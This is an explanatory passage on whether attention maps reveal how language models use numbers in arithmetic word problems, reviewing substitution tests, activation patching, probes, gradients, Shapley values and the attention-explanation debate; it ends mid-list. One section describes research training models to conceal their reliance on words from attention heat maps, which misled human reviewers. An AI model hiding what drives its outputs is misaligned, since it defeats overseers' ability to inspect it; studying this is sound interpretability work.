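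A redundant number causes a different difficulty. Suppose the question added that Dave had 12 tickets after his loss. If someone then changed only the 14 to 16, the question would contradict itself and there would be no correct answer to compare with. Changing the 12 to 14 as well makes the problem consistent again, but the result can only show that the model uses at least one of the two numbers. Either number is enough to solve the problem, so a person who starts from the 12 has not overlooked anything.

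A model can also give the right answer to a question it never saw. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) trained several networks on complete problems. These networks were of an older type that produced an equation instead of a written solution. They then removed the question from the test problems, leaving only the story. The best network still got 77.7% right on one standard collection and 64.4% on another, compared with 88.7% and 82.2% for complete problems.

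In one of their examples, Jack has 8 pens and Mary has 5, and Jack gives 3 to Mary. A network that has learned to subtract after "gave" produces 8 − 3 = 5, which is right if the question is how many pens Jack has. If the 3 is changed to 4, it produces 4, which is also right, so it can pass a substitution test without using the question. But if the question is how many pens Mary has, the answer should be 5 + 3 = 8, and the network is wrong. To establish that a number has the right role, a tester has to change the question or the story as well as the number. Patel and colleagues used such variations to build SVAMP, the collection of problems that Chen and colleagues later drew on.

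They also built a deliberately limited network that had no information about word order. When a problem described 3 letters at every house and 8 houses, the network put all of its attention on the word "every" and multiplied, which gave the correct answer of 24. When the problem instead gave 3 letters at every house and 24 letters in all, and asked for the number of houses, the network still attended to "every" and calculated 3 × 24 = 72. Both equations used the numbers in the problem, but the second should have divided them because 24 was now the total.

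Quantities that a solution should leave out need the same treatment. If the 90 yellow peaches become 50, the number of red and green ones stays at 22, so a model that keeps its answer has behaved correctly. It may have used the word "yellow" to exclude the number, or it may never have processed the number at all. Asking for the total of red and yellow peaches, which is 96 in the original problem, helps distinguish these cases. An apparent failure to ignore a number can also be a reasonable reading of the text. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) found that most of the effect of adding supposedly irrelevant facts disappeared when problems where the added fact might have mattered were removed.

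### What substitution results from 2025 and 2026 show

Number substitution needs no access to a model's weights, so anyone can try it on closed models as well as open ones. The best-known version is the benchmark *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Accuracy varied when only the names changed, and varied more when the numbers changed. Many readers took this as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

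Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original open models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The new problems contained larger numbers than the old ones, and after the researchers controlled for number size, the change remained significant in only 4 of those 8 models. One of these 4, phi-2, did worse on the new numbers when it did the calculation itself but not when it wrote a short program to do it. It evidently put the right quantities in the right places but made arithmetic errors.

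A drop in accuracy after substitution can therefore come from harder arithmetic rather than from the model ignoring quantities. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these causes, but the specific wrong answers can help. If Dave spends 7 tickets, a model that answers 12 has probably ignored the 7, and one that answers 2 has probably stuck to the old solution, while an answer of 6 looks like a subtraction error.

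Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, kept the numbers small and automated the procedure. A language model extracts the equation from each problem and proposes new values, and a program recomputes the answer. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 48/2 = 72. The new version changes 48 to 30 and rewrites "half as many" as "a fifth as many", which makes 30 + 30/5 = 36. Some problems mention a number twice, for instance as the seats at a table and later as the people at each of the remaining tables. If the second mention keeps its old value, the question no longer matches the recomputed answer, and a model may fail because of that error. After checks for such errors, 732 of 1,885 GSM8K problems were left.

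GPT-OSS, an open model with 120 billion parameters, solved 87.8% of these GSM8K problems with changed numbers. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 solved 80.6% and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma4 solved 74.2%. On two collections of shorter problems, all three solved between 96.6% and 100%. Barker and colleagues report the GSM8K results as drops of 12, 19 and 26 points from a perfect score. A perfect score is a suitable baseline for GPT-OSS because they kept only problems it had already solved. But DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma4 had solved only 83% and 81% of the original 2,000 problems, so part of their drop probably comes from problems they would have missed with the old numbers too. Even GPT-OSS's score would probably fall somewhat on a second test, because the problems were chosen for its success on the first. The results are consistent with the models using the quantities in most school problems,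 but accuracy alone can't explain the remaining failures.

New values can also change the problem itself, and *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that altering numbers modifies the mathematical constraints. For example, if Dave spent 13 tickets, he would have −1 left, and it would be hard to mark a model wrong for objecting or answering 0.

### Blocking attention and patching activations

Substitution shows that the answer depends on a quantity, but not how information about the quantity reaches the answer. Researchers can test one possible route by blocking an attention link. They set the score from one position to another to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that attention weight exactly zero. If the model no longer answers correctly when the equals sign cannot attend to the 10, it seems to need that link.

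The test can miss real use if the value arrives by another route. It can also find use where there is none, because the softmax redistributes the blocked position's weight among the others. In the earlier example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for the 10, the 12 and the 14, blocking the 10 raises the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. The 12 and the 14 now contribute three times as much to the head's output, which may cause an error even if the model doesn't use the 10. Blocking a link to an unimportant word with a similar weight is a useful comparison.

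Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one saved from another run of the model. For Dave's problem, a researcher runs the model on the version with 7 tickets and saves the hidden state at the 7 in the sentence about the toys, after a chosen layer. The researcher then runs the original version and replaces the hidden state at the 10 with the saved one. If the model now answers 5, the information at that position determined the answer. Any other new answer shows only that the replacement disturbed the calculation.

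In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) applied this stricter criterion to chains of two to six lookups among invented facts, such as which made-up name stands in a given relation to another. They patched the position where the model had written an intermediate result and counted how often the final answer changed to the one that followed from the replacement. In Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, the answer changed this way in 76.9% of cases after layer 8, compared with 11.3% when they patched a random position. When they edited the written text instead, it did so in 88.2% of cases.

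They conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its written steps, because a model may reread a transcript that has become inconsistent and adjust to it. Patching could also understate that reliance. A patch after layer 8 leaves the first eight layers at that position unchanged, so later positions can still pick up the original name from them. Even patching the fact in the prompt, which should always work, changed the answer as predicted in only 83% of cases. A patch in the earliest layers does little more than swap one token for another, and patching had no effect from layer 20 of 36 onwards, presumably because the model had already read the relevant information. A null result in one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a number. These lookups also don't involve any arithmetic.

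### What a probe can recover

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's hidden states. If a probe can predict from the hidden state at the equals sign whether Dave spent 10 tickets or 7, the value can be recovered from that state, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. A probe might well succeed on the GPT-2 Medium that dropped the 10, since that model had just written the number. The result also depends on the probe, because a powerful one can compute things from the hidden state that the model never computes.

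Jia and Mu's experiments illustrate that a probe can read a property from a model's hidden states without providing a reliable way to control it. Their probes predicted, with accuracies of up to 86%, whether Gemma would follow an altered step to a wrong answer. They then added a direction found by one of the probes to the hidden states while the model wrote. Over 11,556 runs, adding a single direction never reliably changed what the model did. Adding eight directions together, at the strongest setting, changed 14 of the 57 cases in which it had followed the error. Flawed labels can also inflate a probe's accuracy. An early probe appeared to distinguish ignored, corrected and followed errors with 99.9% accuracy, but the figure fell to 75% with better labels, because the original labels had partly recorded which kind of alteration Jia and Mu had made.

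### Gradients and Shapley values

A gradient measures how much the score of the answer would change if a token's input vector changed very slightly. For a token vector $x$ and the score $f$ of the answer token, two common summaries are

$$S_{\text{norm}} = \lVert \nabla_x f \rVert_1, \qquad S_{\text{input}} = \nabla_x f \cdot x$$

One gradient-based score for a token adds up the absolute sizes of the gradient's components. Another multiplies the gradient by the token's vector and can be negative. Both take little compute, since one backward pass through the model gives the scores for every token. But the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the vector, and replacing "10" with "7" is a larger change, so a large gradient doesn't necessarily mean that the replacement would change the answer to 5.

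*Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to apply gradients to written reasoning. Wu and colleagues took 50 short GSM8K questions and marked by hand the tokens that matter for the answer, mostly numbers and words for operations, such as "increased". They then computed both summaries for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, along with versions that compare the model's answer with another possible one. The relevant tokens had lower scores when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, but those scores also changed less when Wu and colleagues reworded the questions or ran the model again.

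Scores can be lower even if the model relied on the numbers just as much. Wu and colleagues suggest that influence spreads over more tokens when the text is longer. They also took the gradient of the final answer with the written reasoning held fixed, which misses any influence that passes through the choice of words. If a model copies its answer from "12 − 10 = 2", the gradient may be large at that last 2 and small at the 14 in the question, although the 14 determined the 12. GPT-J solved only 2 of the 50 problems with a chain of thought and 1 without, so the scores mostly describe how it reached wrong answers. Wu and colleagues also note that different gradient methods gave significantly different values.

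Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are numbers in the text and the payoff is, for example, the probability of the correct answer. The researcher blanks out all the numbers, restores them one at a time and records how much each adds. A number's Shapley value is its average addition over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N| - |S| - 1)!}{|N|!} \big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

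Here $N$ is the set of all numbers, $S$ is a set already restored, and $v(S)$ is the payoff with only $S$ in place. The method handles duplicate numbers well. Suppose the model needs either the 10 in the question or the 10 in the sentence about the toys. Removing one of them changes nothing, so a test that removes one number at a time would show no effect for either. In the Shapley calculation, whichever 10 is restored first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so averaging over the orders gives each a value of 1/2.

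The 2023 experiment with GPT-4 used Shapley values for this reason, replacing the missing numbers with underscores. In its one sample solution, influence was spread over more of the earlier numbers in GPT-4 than in two older models. This is consistent with a model that checks several copies, but one solution can't establish a trend. The method also takes a lot of computation, since twelve numbers form 4,096 sets. Models don't normally continue text full of blanks, so their behaviour on it may be a poor guide to what they do with the full problem.

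The values also don't show how the numbers work together. The subtraction 12 − 10 needs both numbers. If the payoff is 1 when both are in place and 0 otherwise, whichever number is added last raises the payoff by 1, and each again gets a value of 1/2. Two quantities that are both needed therefore get the same values as two copies of one quantity, either of which would be enough.

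## The wider dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019 researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain what a model does. Most of their models were text classifiers, which assign a label to a text, such as positive or negative to a film review. A typical one was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted states, and a final layer turns the sum into a label. Each text has only one set of weights, so researchers could draw a heat map over its words and test whether the weights reflect importance without first averaging over layers or heads.

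### Two tests on text classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined the assumption that highly weighted words are responsible for the output. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
2. A very different set of weights should also lead to a different prediction.
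3. In recurrent models, the weights agree only weakly with other measures, and very different weights often leave the prediction almost unchanged.
4. The weights therefore don't faithfully explain the predictions of these models.

For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention and compared that ranking with two others, one based on gradients and one based on how much the output changed when each word was deleted. They did this for seven classification datasets (including film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, news and hospital records), four question-answering datasets, and one where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, and is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The table gives the average τ between attention and gradients, as a range where the values differ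 between a dataset's two labels.

| Dataset | Recurrent model | Model without context |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN news | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The last column comes from a simpler model in which each hidden state depends only on its own word. Agreement was much higher for this model, and Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the low agreement elsewhere. That network mixes information from the whole text into every hidden state, but the heat map assigns each state's weight to a single word.

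For the second test, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, where 1 is positive. Weights that emphasized "was" gave the same score. The main exception was the records of patients with diabetes, which often contain a few decisive words. Changing the weights for those records did change the prediction.

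Some arithmetic explains why such alternatives are easy to find. If $\theta$ holds the final layer's parameters, $h_t$ is the hidden state at word $t$ and $\alpha_t$ is its weight, the score of a two-label classifier is

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

The total score is a weighted average of the scores that the hidden states would get on their own. If the network has spread a review's negative tone so widely that each state would score between −5 and −4, any weights produce a total in that range, and the probability of a positive review stays between 0.7% and 1.8%. Even when the individual scores vary a lot, many different sets of weights can produce the same total, because an average IMDB review has 179 tokens.

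### Alternative weights that a model can produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but objected to the second because no model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for alternatives separately for each text, whereas a real model has to compute its weights for all texts with the same parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using six of the classification datasets.

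They first tested whether the models needed learned attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight and comparing their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. On the two news datasets the scores barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so they excluded both datasets from the remaining tests. If a model does as well without learned attention, a small effect from shuffling its weights is no evidence about models that need it. On the diabetes records, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

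They also trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights normally vary. The weights were similar each time for film-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising.

The third and fourth tests belong together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while moving its attention elsewhere. Its training objective was to minimise

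$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where the first term measures how far the adversary's predictions $\hat{y}_a$ are from the original's, the second measures how far its attention weights are from the original's, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Such models exist. On all four remaining datasets, some adversaries came within 0.01 of the original F1 score with clearly different weights, although the weights were less extreme than those from the text-by-text search.

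Wiegreffe and Pinter then froze various sets of weights into a simpler network that processes each word without any context, and trained the rest of that network around them. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the frozen weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| None (the simple network learns its own) | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
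| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself. On both film-review datasets, it did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. The Anemia dataset is an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to uneven data and to an adversary whose weights had stayed closer to the original's. They conclude that ordinary training teaches attention something about which words matter, and that adversarial weights lose this information.

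This is good evidence that trained weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence about how either recurrent model reaches its predictions. The adversary whose weights brought the simple network down to 0.700 on IMDB scored 0.905 itself. It may have carried the information in "waste" over to the hidden state at a neighbouring word and attended there, where a network without context would find nothing useful. Its weights could then accurately show which positions it attended to and still be a bad guide to which words mattered. Similarly, attention on the 10 in Dave's problem may not show that a model uses the value 10, because the hidden state at that position may carry information from other words.

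### Two meanings of "explanation"

Part of the disagreement is over what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace require an explanation to be faithful, so a heavily weighted word must have been responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that other researchers also accept an explanation if it is plausible, meaning that people find it a convincing reason for the output, whether or not it describes what the model did. In that sense, a second explanation doesn't refute the first, so attention can offer "an explanation; not the explanation". They agree that requiring a unique explanation makes sense under the stricter meaning, and that their own adversarial models should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account.

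The main results are compatible once the two meanings of "explanation" are separated. In recurrent classifiers, an attention heat map does not reliably show which words determined the output, but ordinary training does produce attention weights that contain some information about word importance. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, a 2024 mathematical analysis, notes that no theory has settled the dispute.

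The claim about numbers needs the stricter meaning, since a map that looks reasonable can't show that Llama3-8B's answer depended on the 10. The "an explanation" defence also makes it harder to maintain the diagnostic form of the claim, that a faint column shows the model dropped the number. If the map is only one of several accounts of how the model reached its answer, a number that is faint in it could be prominent in another.

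The defence is still in use. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) relies on it for a model that highlights sentences in court cases, but also tests whether removing the most attended sentences changes the prediction. That test is much better evidence than the highlighting.

### Removing attention and hiding it

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested weights that their classifiers had actually computed. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. In recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, it changed in only about 9% to 14% of texts, though removing the top sentence usually affected the output more than removing a random one. A text often contains several sentences that would each be enough for the right label, so a model can use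 the top sentence without needing it, just as Llama3-8B can take Dave's 10 from either of two places.

To allow for this, Serrano and Smith removed items one by one, ranked by either attention weights or gradients, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model that mixed context into its hidden states, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In models without that mixing, attention generally did as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's correlations.

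None of this shows that a model can rely on a word it hardly attends to. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to do exactly that. They chose a set $I$ of words for each task and added a penalty for attending to them:

$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big)$$

In one task, Pruthi and colleagues attached an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia to film reviews and used BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, to classify the reviews. Its accuracy was 90.8%, or 50.4% without the review. They then penalised attention to the review from the position that BERT uses for its prediction. Even the head that attended most to the review now gave it less than 0.01% of its attention on average, but accuracy was still 90.7%.

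Another of their tasks is close to the question about numbers. The model predicts from a reference letter whether a graduate programme accepted the student. The letter ends with a percentile, such as 99.0, and a rank in words. BERT was right 74.7% of the time with these details and 68.2% without them. With the penalty, its average attention to the percentile and rank fell from 2.6% to below 0.1%, and its accuracy was 76.2%.

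Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which models use words that receive little attention. Their simplest network, which processes each word without context, lengthened the vectors of the words it was penalised for attending to. A head adds up weighted vectors, so a weight of 0.001 on a vector of length 1,000 contributes as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. Measures that combine each weight with its value vector would detect this. Their recurrent network moved the information to neighbouring words. When the researchers set its attention to gendered pronouns to zero, it still identified people's genders correctly over 99% of the time, while the network without context fell to about 50%, the level of guessing.

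The altered maps also misled people. Three graduate students looked at heat maps from models that guessed whether someone was a physician or a surgeon, partly from gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention and 0% when they saw the altered attention, although the models still relied on gender.

Ordinary language models aren't trained to hide what they attend to, so we can't tell from these results how often a faint column is misleading in practice. The results are more relevant to MoLSAKI, where a small model is trained to match Llama3-8B's attention map. Pruthi and colleagues show that training that targets attention can drastically change a model's map while the model still relies on the same words, so a closer match wouldn't show that the small model used the numbers any better.

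### Methods made to measure importance

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why researchers were using attention to find which input words mattered most for a prediction. That was the goal in most of the papers in the dispute, usually for the benefit of a developer who needs an accurate answer. Gradients, word removal and similar methods are designed for that purpose. A gradient takes account of the whole path from a word's input vector to the output, whereas attention describes one point on the path, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. Gradients are also easy to compute, so convenience is not a good reason to use attention instead. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd to validate attention by comparing it with gradients when researchers could just use the gradients.

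The best reply is that a stepwise map can address a question that importance scores leave open. A score may show that Dave's answer depends on the 10, but not at which step the model picked up the 10 or which head moved it. Someone trying to repair the GPT-2 Medium that left out the subtraction would want to know both. Bastings and Filippova accept this kind of research and call the study of attention's role a justified goal. They also acknowledge that importance methods have faults, because removing words produces unnatural inputs and a list of scores for separate words can't fully explain a prediction. But the reply defends attention only as a way to trace how the number moved through the model, after some other method has established that the answer depends on it.

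One could also reply that attention sometimes works better than plain gradients. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared the two in seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, averaging attention over all layers and heads. They kept the 20% of tokens that each method ranked highest and counted how often those tokens preserved the model's prediction better than 50 random selections of the same size. Attention beat gradients on short film-review sentences.

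The result depended heavily on what the researchers did with the other 80% of the tokens. When Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention's selection beat the random ones 86% of the time if the remaining tokens were deleted. That fell to 43%, worse than chance, if they were replaced with words from other texts. The gradient's selection beat the random ones about 83% to 84% of the time either way. So attention isn't always the poorer measure, but a single test can't establish that it is a good one.

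### From one attention layer to many

Llama3-8B has 32 layers of attention and writes text instead of choosing a label, so some findings about classifiers don't apply to it. The clearest example is the finding that attention weights often hardly mattered to a classifier's output. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) traced this to the type of task. A classifier with a single input text uses the same learned query for every text, and they argue that its attention only filters individual words. In translation, the query depends on what the model has written so far. A language model's query at the equals sign in "12 − 10 =" likewise depends on the text before it.

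When Vashishth and colleagues trained models with equal attention weights, the single-text classifiers lost about 0.5 percentage points of accuracy on average. A translation model fell from 31.3 to 20.9 on BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. The accuracy of a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another fell from 75.7% to 33.9%.

The design of the model largely guarantees that last drop, so it is weaker support for attention than it looks. The second sentence influences the prediction only through the attention weights, so equal weights remove that influence entirely, and with three possible labels, 33.9% is about what guessing would achieve. A model can also need attention without its weights showing which words matter. Jain and Wallace found modest correlations on this kind of task too, at around 0.4, and weaker ones on questions about news. A language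 model certainly needs attention, but this doesn't make its attention map easy to interpret.

The problem of mixed hidden states does apply to Chen and colleagues' map. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that information from different tokens mixes heavily across layers, although most positions keep a recognisable trace of their original token. The map comes from layer 13 of Llama3-8B, where the hidden states at the numbers have been through twelve layers of mixing. The high correlations in models without context suggest that attention in the earliest layers might be easier to connect to particular words, but the map doesn't come from those layers.

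Different attention weights can also produce the same output in a transformer. For example, if a head has value vectors with 64 components and attends to 100 positions, its weights must meet 64 conditions to keep the output the same and one more to add up to 1. With 100 weights, that leaves at least 35 dimensions of freedom, so infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this analysis largely ignores a limit set by the key vectors. A model computes its weights from queries and keys of limited length, so it may be unable to produce some of the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made much the same objection to weights that no model produced. Even so, heads with different attention maps may pass on the same information.

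Serrano and Smith did not test models that generate text. These models choose from thousands of possible next words, so almost any disturbance can change the output, and a change therefore reveals little. Arithmetic partly avoids this problem because a researcher can change a number and check whether the model gives the one answer that is now correct.

### Shifting attention in models that write text

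In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried to settle the matter for text-writing models by changing their attention directly. They added a fixed bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax, in every layer and head. With the largest bonus, 2.0, average attention to these function words rose by 16% in one model (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in another (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). The effects they report are in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning an improvement:

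| Model | Size of the test | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 10 random seeds, 100 samples | No significant improvement (at most +0.33) |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 seeds, 50 samples | From +2.82 to −1.53 depending on distance, about zero overall |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 seeds | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 seeds | Harm of up to 5.03 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that extra attention to function words mostly left the models' behaviour unchanged, and that average attention describes a model's processing but doesn't drive it. They acknowledge several limits. They confirmed the rise in attention only for words five tokens back, while the lack of an effect matters most at 40 to 90 tokens. Two seeds are too few for a firm result on the Llama models. All the models had fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, and the texts were English Wikipedia articles cut to 512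 tokens. Because they applied a uniform attention bonus, they also can't tell what would happen if only certain heads or layers changed.

There are more serious doubts about what Dangal and Shakya measured. A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's exponentiated score by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Within a single head, it would raise the function words' weights by only 16% to 24% if those words already held around 80% of the attention. The starting values also nearly match the reported average attention for all tokens at that distance (0.0113 and 0.0110). Their check may therefore have covered all tokens five positions back, including many that received no bonus.

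The outcome measure is unclear too. The paper reports changes in "degradation", but the only percentage it defines under that name is the decline in attention with distance. If the experiment used the same measure, it shows how the bonus changed attention but not how it affected the text.

In a separate experiment, Dangal and Shakya did measure behaviour. They gave the models four made-up facts about people with rare names and counted how often the right name ranked above the other three. When the relevant fact was 80 tokens back, it did so in 84.0% of 200 trials for OPT-1.3B and 58.5% for Llama 3.2 1B. They take the comparison as strong evidence that declining attention doesn't predict retrieval. But attention at that distance had fallen by 82% in OPT and 90% in Llama, so the model whose attention fell less also retrieved more. Both models improved as the distance grew, even though attention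 fell, which supports their conclusion better, but the longer distances also changed the spacing between the facts.

None of the tokens that received the bonus were numbers. A comma or a "the" contains little information relevant to the answer, so extra attention to it might have no effect even if the model's subtraction depends on how strongly the equals sign attends to the 10.

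## Whether heavy attention means the value was read

Pruthi and colleagues' simplest network made up for tiny attention weights with very long vectors. A head can also give a number most of its attention but take almost nothing from it, because the vector at that position is very short. Premise 2, that attention to a number's position carries the number's value into the step, can therefore fail because the position passes on too little. It can also fail if the position passes on something other than the number.

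### Weight, length and direction

Cunningham and Muça Cirone designed their contribution weight to measure how much each position adds to a head's output. Write $u_j$ for the value vector from position $j$ after the matrix $W_O$ has converted it to the length of the hidden state. The head's output at position $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} u_j$. Its squared length is its dot product with itself, which splits into one term for each position:

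$$\lVert o_i \rVert^2 = o_i \cdot o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,(o_i \cdot u_j)$$

Dividing each term by the total gives the contribution weight. A dot product equals the two lengths times the cosine of the angle $\theta_{ij}$ between the vectors, so the contribution weight has three factors:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\,(o_i \cdot u_j)}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij} \times \frac{\lVert u_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \times \cos\theta_{ij}$$

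A token's contribution to a head's output depends on its attention weight, the relative length of its vector and the vector's alignment with the output. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens. A number has a weight of 0.6 and the vector (0.1, 0), and another token has a weight of 0.4 and the vector (0, 1). The output is (0.06, 0.4), with a length of about 0.404.

| | Attention weight | Relative length | Alignment | Contribution |
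|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.6 | 0.247 | 0.148 | 2.2% |
| Other token | 0.4 | 2.472 | 0.989 | 97.8% |

An attention map would show the number as the brighter of the two, although it accounts for about 2% of the output.

Contribution weights add up to 1, as attention weights do, but they can be negative or larger than 1. They can therefore show that one token cancels part of what another adds, which attention weights can't. For example, if the number's vector were (0, −0.5), it would cancel three quarters of what the other token adds. The number's contribution would be −3 and the other token's would be 4.

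The same formula works for a whole layer if $o_i$ is the combined output of all its heads. A head that adds little to that output then has little effect on the result, whereas a plain average over heads, such as the one used for Chen and colleagues' maps, weights every head equally.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how well parts of the formula predict the full contribution weight. The table gives the share of the variation that each part explains in Llama-3.1-8B on text from GSM8K:

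| Known factors | First token | All later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.5% | 45.5% |
| Weight and relative length | 14.5% | 58.7% |
| Weight and alignment | 60.2% | 86.3% |
| Relative length and alignment | 68.9% | 2.6% |

For tokens after the first, which include nearly all numbers, the attention weight explains more of the variation than any other single factor, but less than half of it. For these tokens, the vector's direction matters more than its length.

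Earlier work had corrected for length alone. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) multiplied each of BERT's attention weights by the length of the converted value vector, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Other researchers had found that BERT attends heavily to punctuation and to the special markers that separate passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors at those positions contributed little, because the heads that attended most to a separator tended to give it a short vector (a rank correlation of −0.69). Common words also had shorter vectors, but their attention weights showed no such pattern.

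In the two-token example, Kobayashi and colleagues' measure assigns 0.06 to the number and 0.4 to the other token, or 13% and 87% of the total. These shares are much closer to the contribution weights than the attention weights of 60% and 40% are, but the number's share would still be 13% if its vector pointed directly against the output.

### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are the clearest case of heavy attention that carries little content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, reports that the sinks in typical language models are mostly first tokens, strong delimiters and words with little meaning.

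A common explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. If the weight goes to a token with a short value vector, the head's output is close to zero and the hidden state hardly changes.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. The value vector is longest at the apostrophe and shortest at the beginning marker, so the head makes a large change when it attends to the apostrophe and almost none when it attends to the marker.

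Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models need attention sinks, such as the marker at the beginning of the text, because repeated attention would otherwise blend the hidden states together. They changed one word in a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the beginning marker. They also predict stronger sinks in larger models, and in a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, the marker received almost 80% of the attention. Sinks therefore occur in large models as well as the small ones used in most of this literature, although Su and colleagues describe newer designs that reduce them with gates in the attention block.

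In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token, the attention sink, received 71% of the attention on ordinary web text but made only 14% of the contribution. Their figures for the 3-billion-parameter model are identical to three decimal places, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. They also found that the model's predictions got steadily worse as they shrank the sink's value vector. This vector points slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2. They suggest that the sink cancels the small amounts a head picks up from many barely relevant tokens.

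Because sinks exist, premise 2 can't be a general rule about attention, but numbers in a word problem are not usually sinks. A number could become one in a model that puts no marker at the beginning of its text. If a problem began "48 friends bought clips", the 48 would be the first token and might take most of the attention for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues left out the first token in their 200-problem measurement, which would prevent this error, but a map with a column for every number would include the 48.

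### Removing tokens from GSM8K text

A better formula for a head's output doesn't necessarily identify the tokens that matter to the whole model. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this by removing tokens in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They compared four measures:

- the attention weight
- the weight times the length of the value vector
- that product divided by the length of the layer's output
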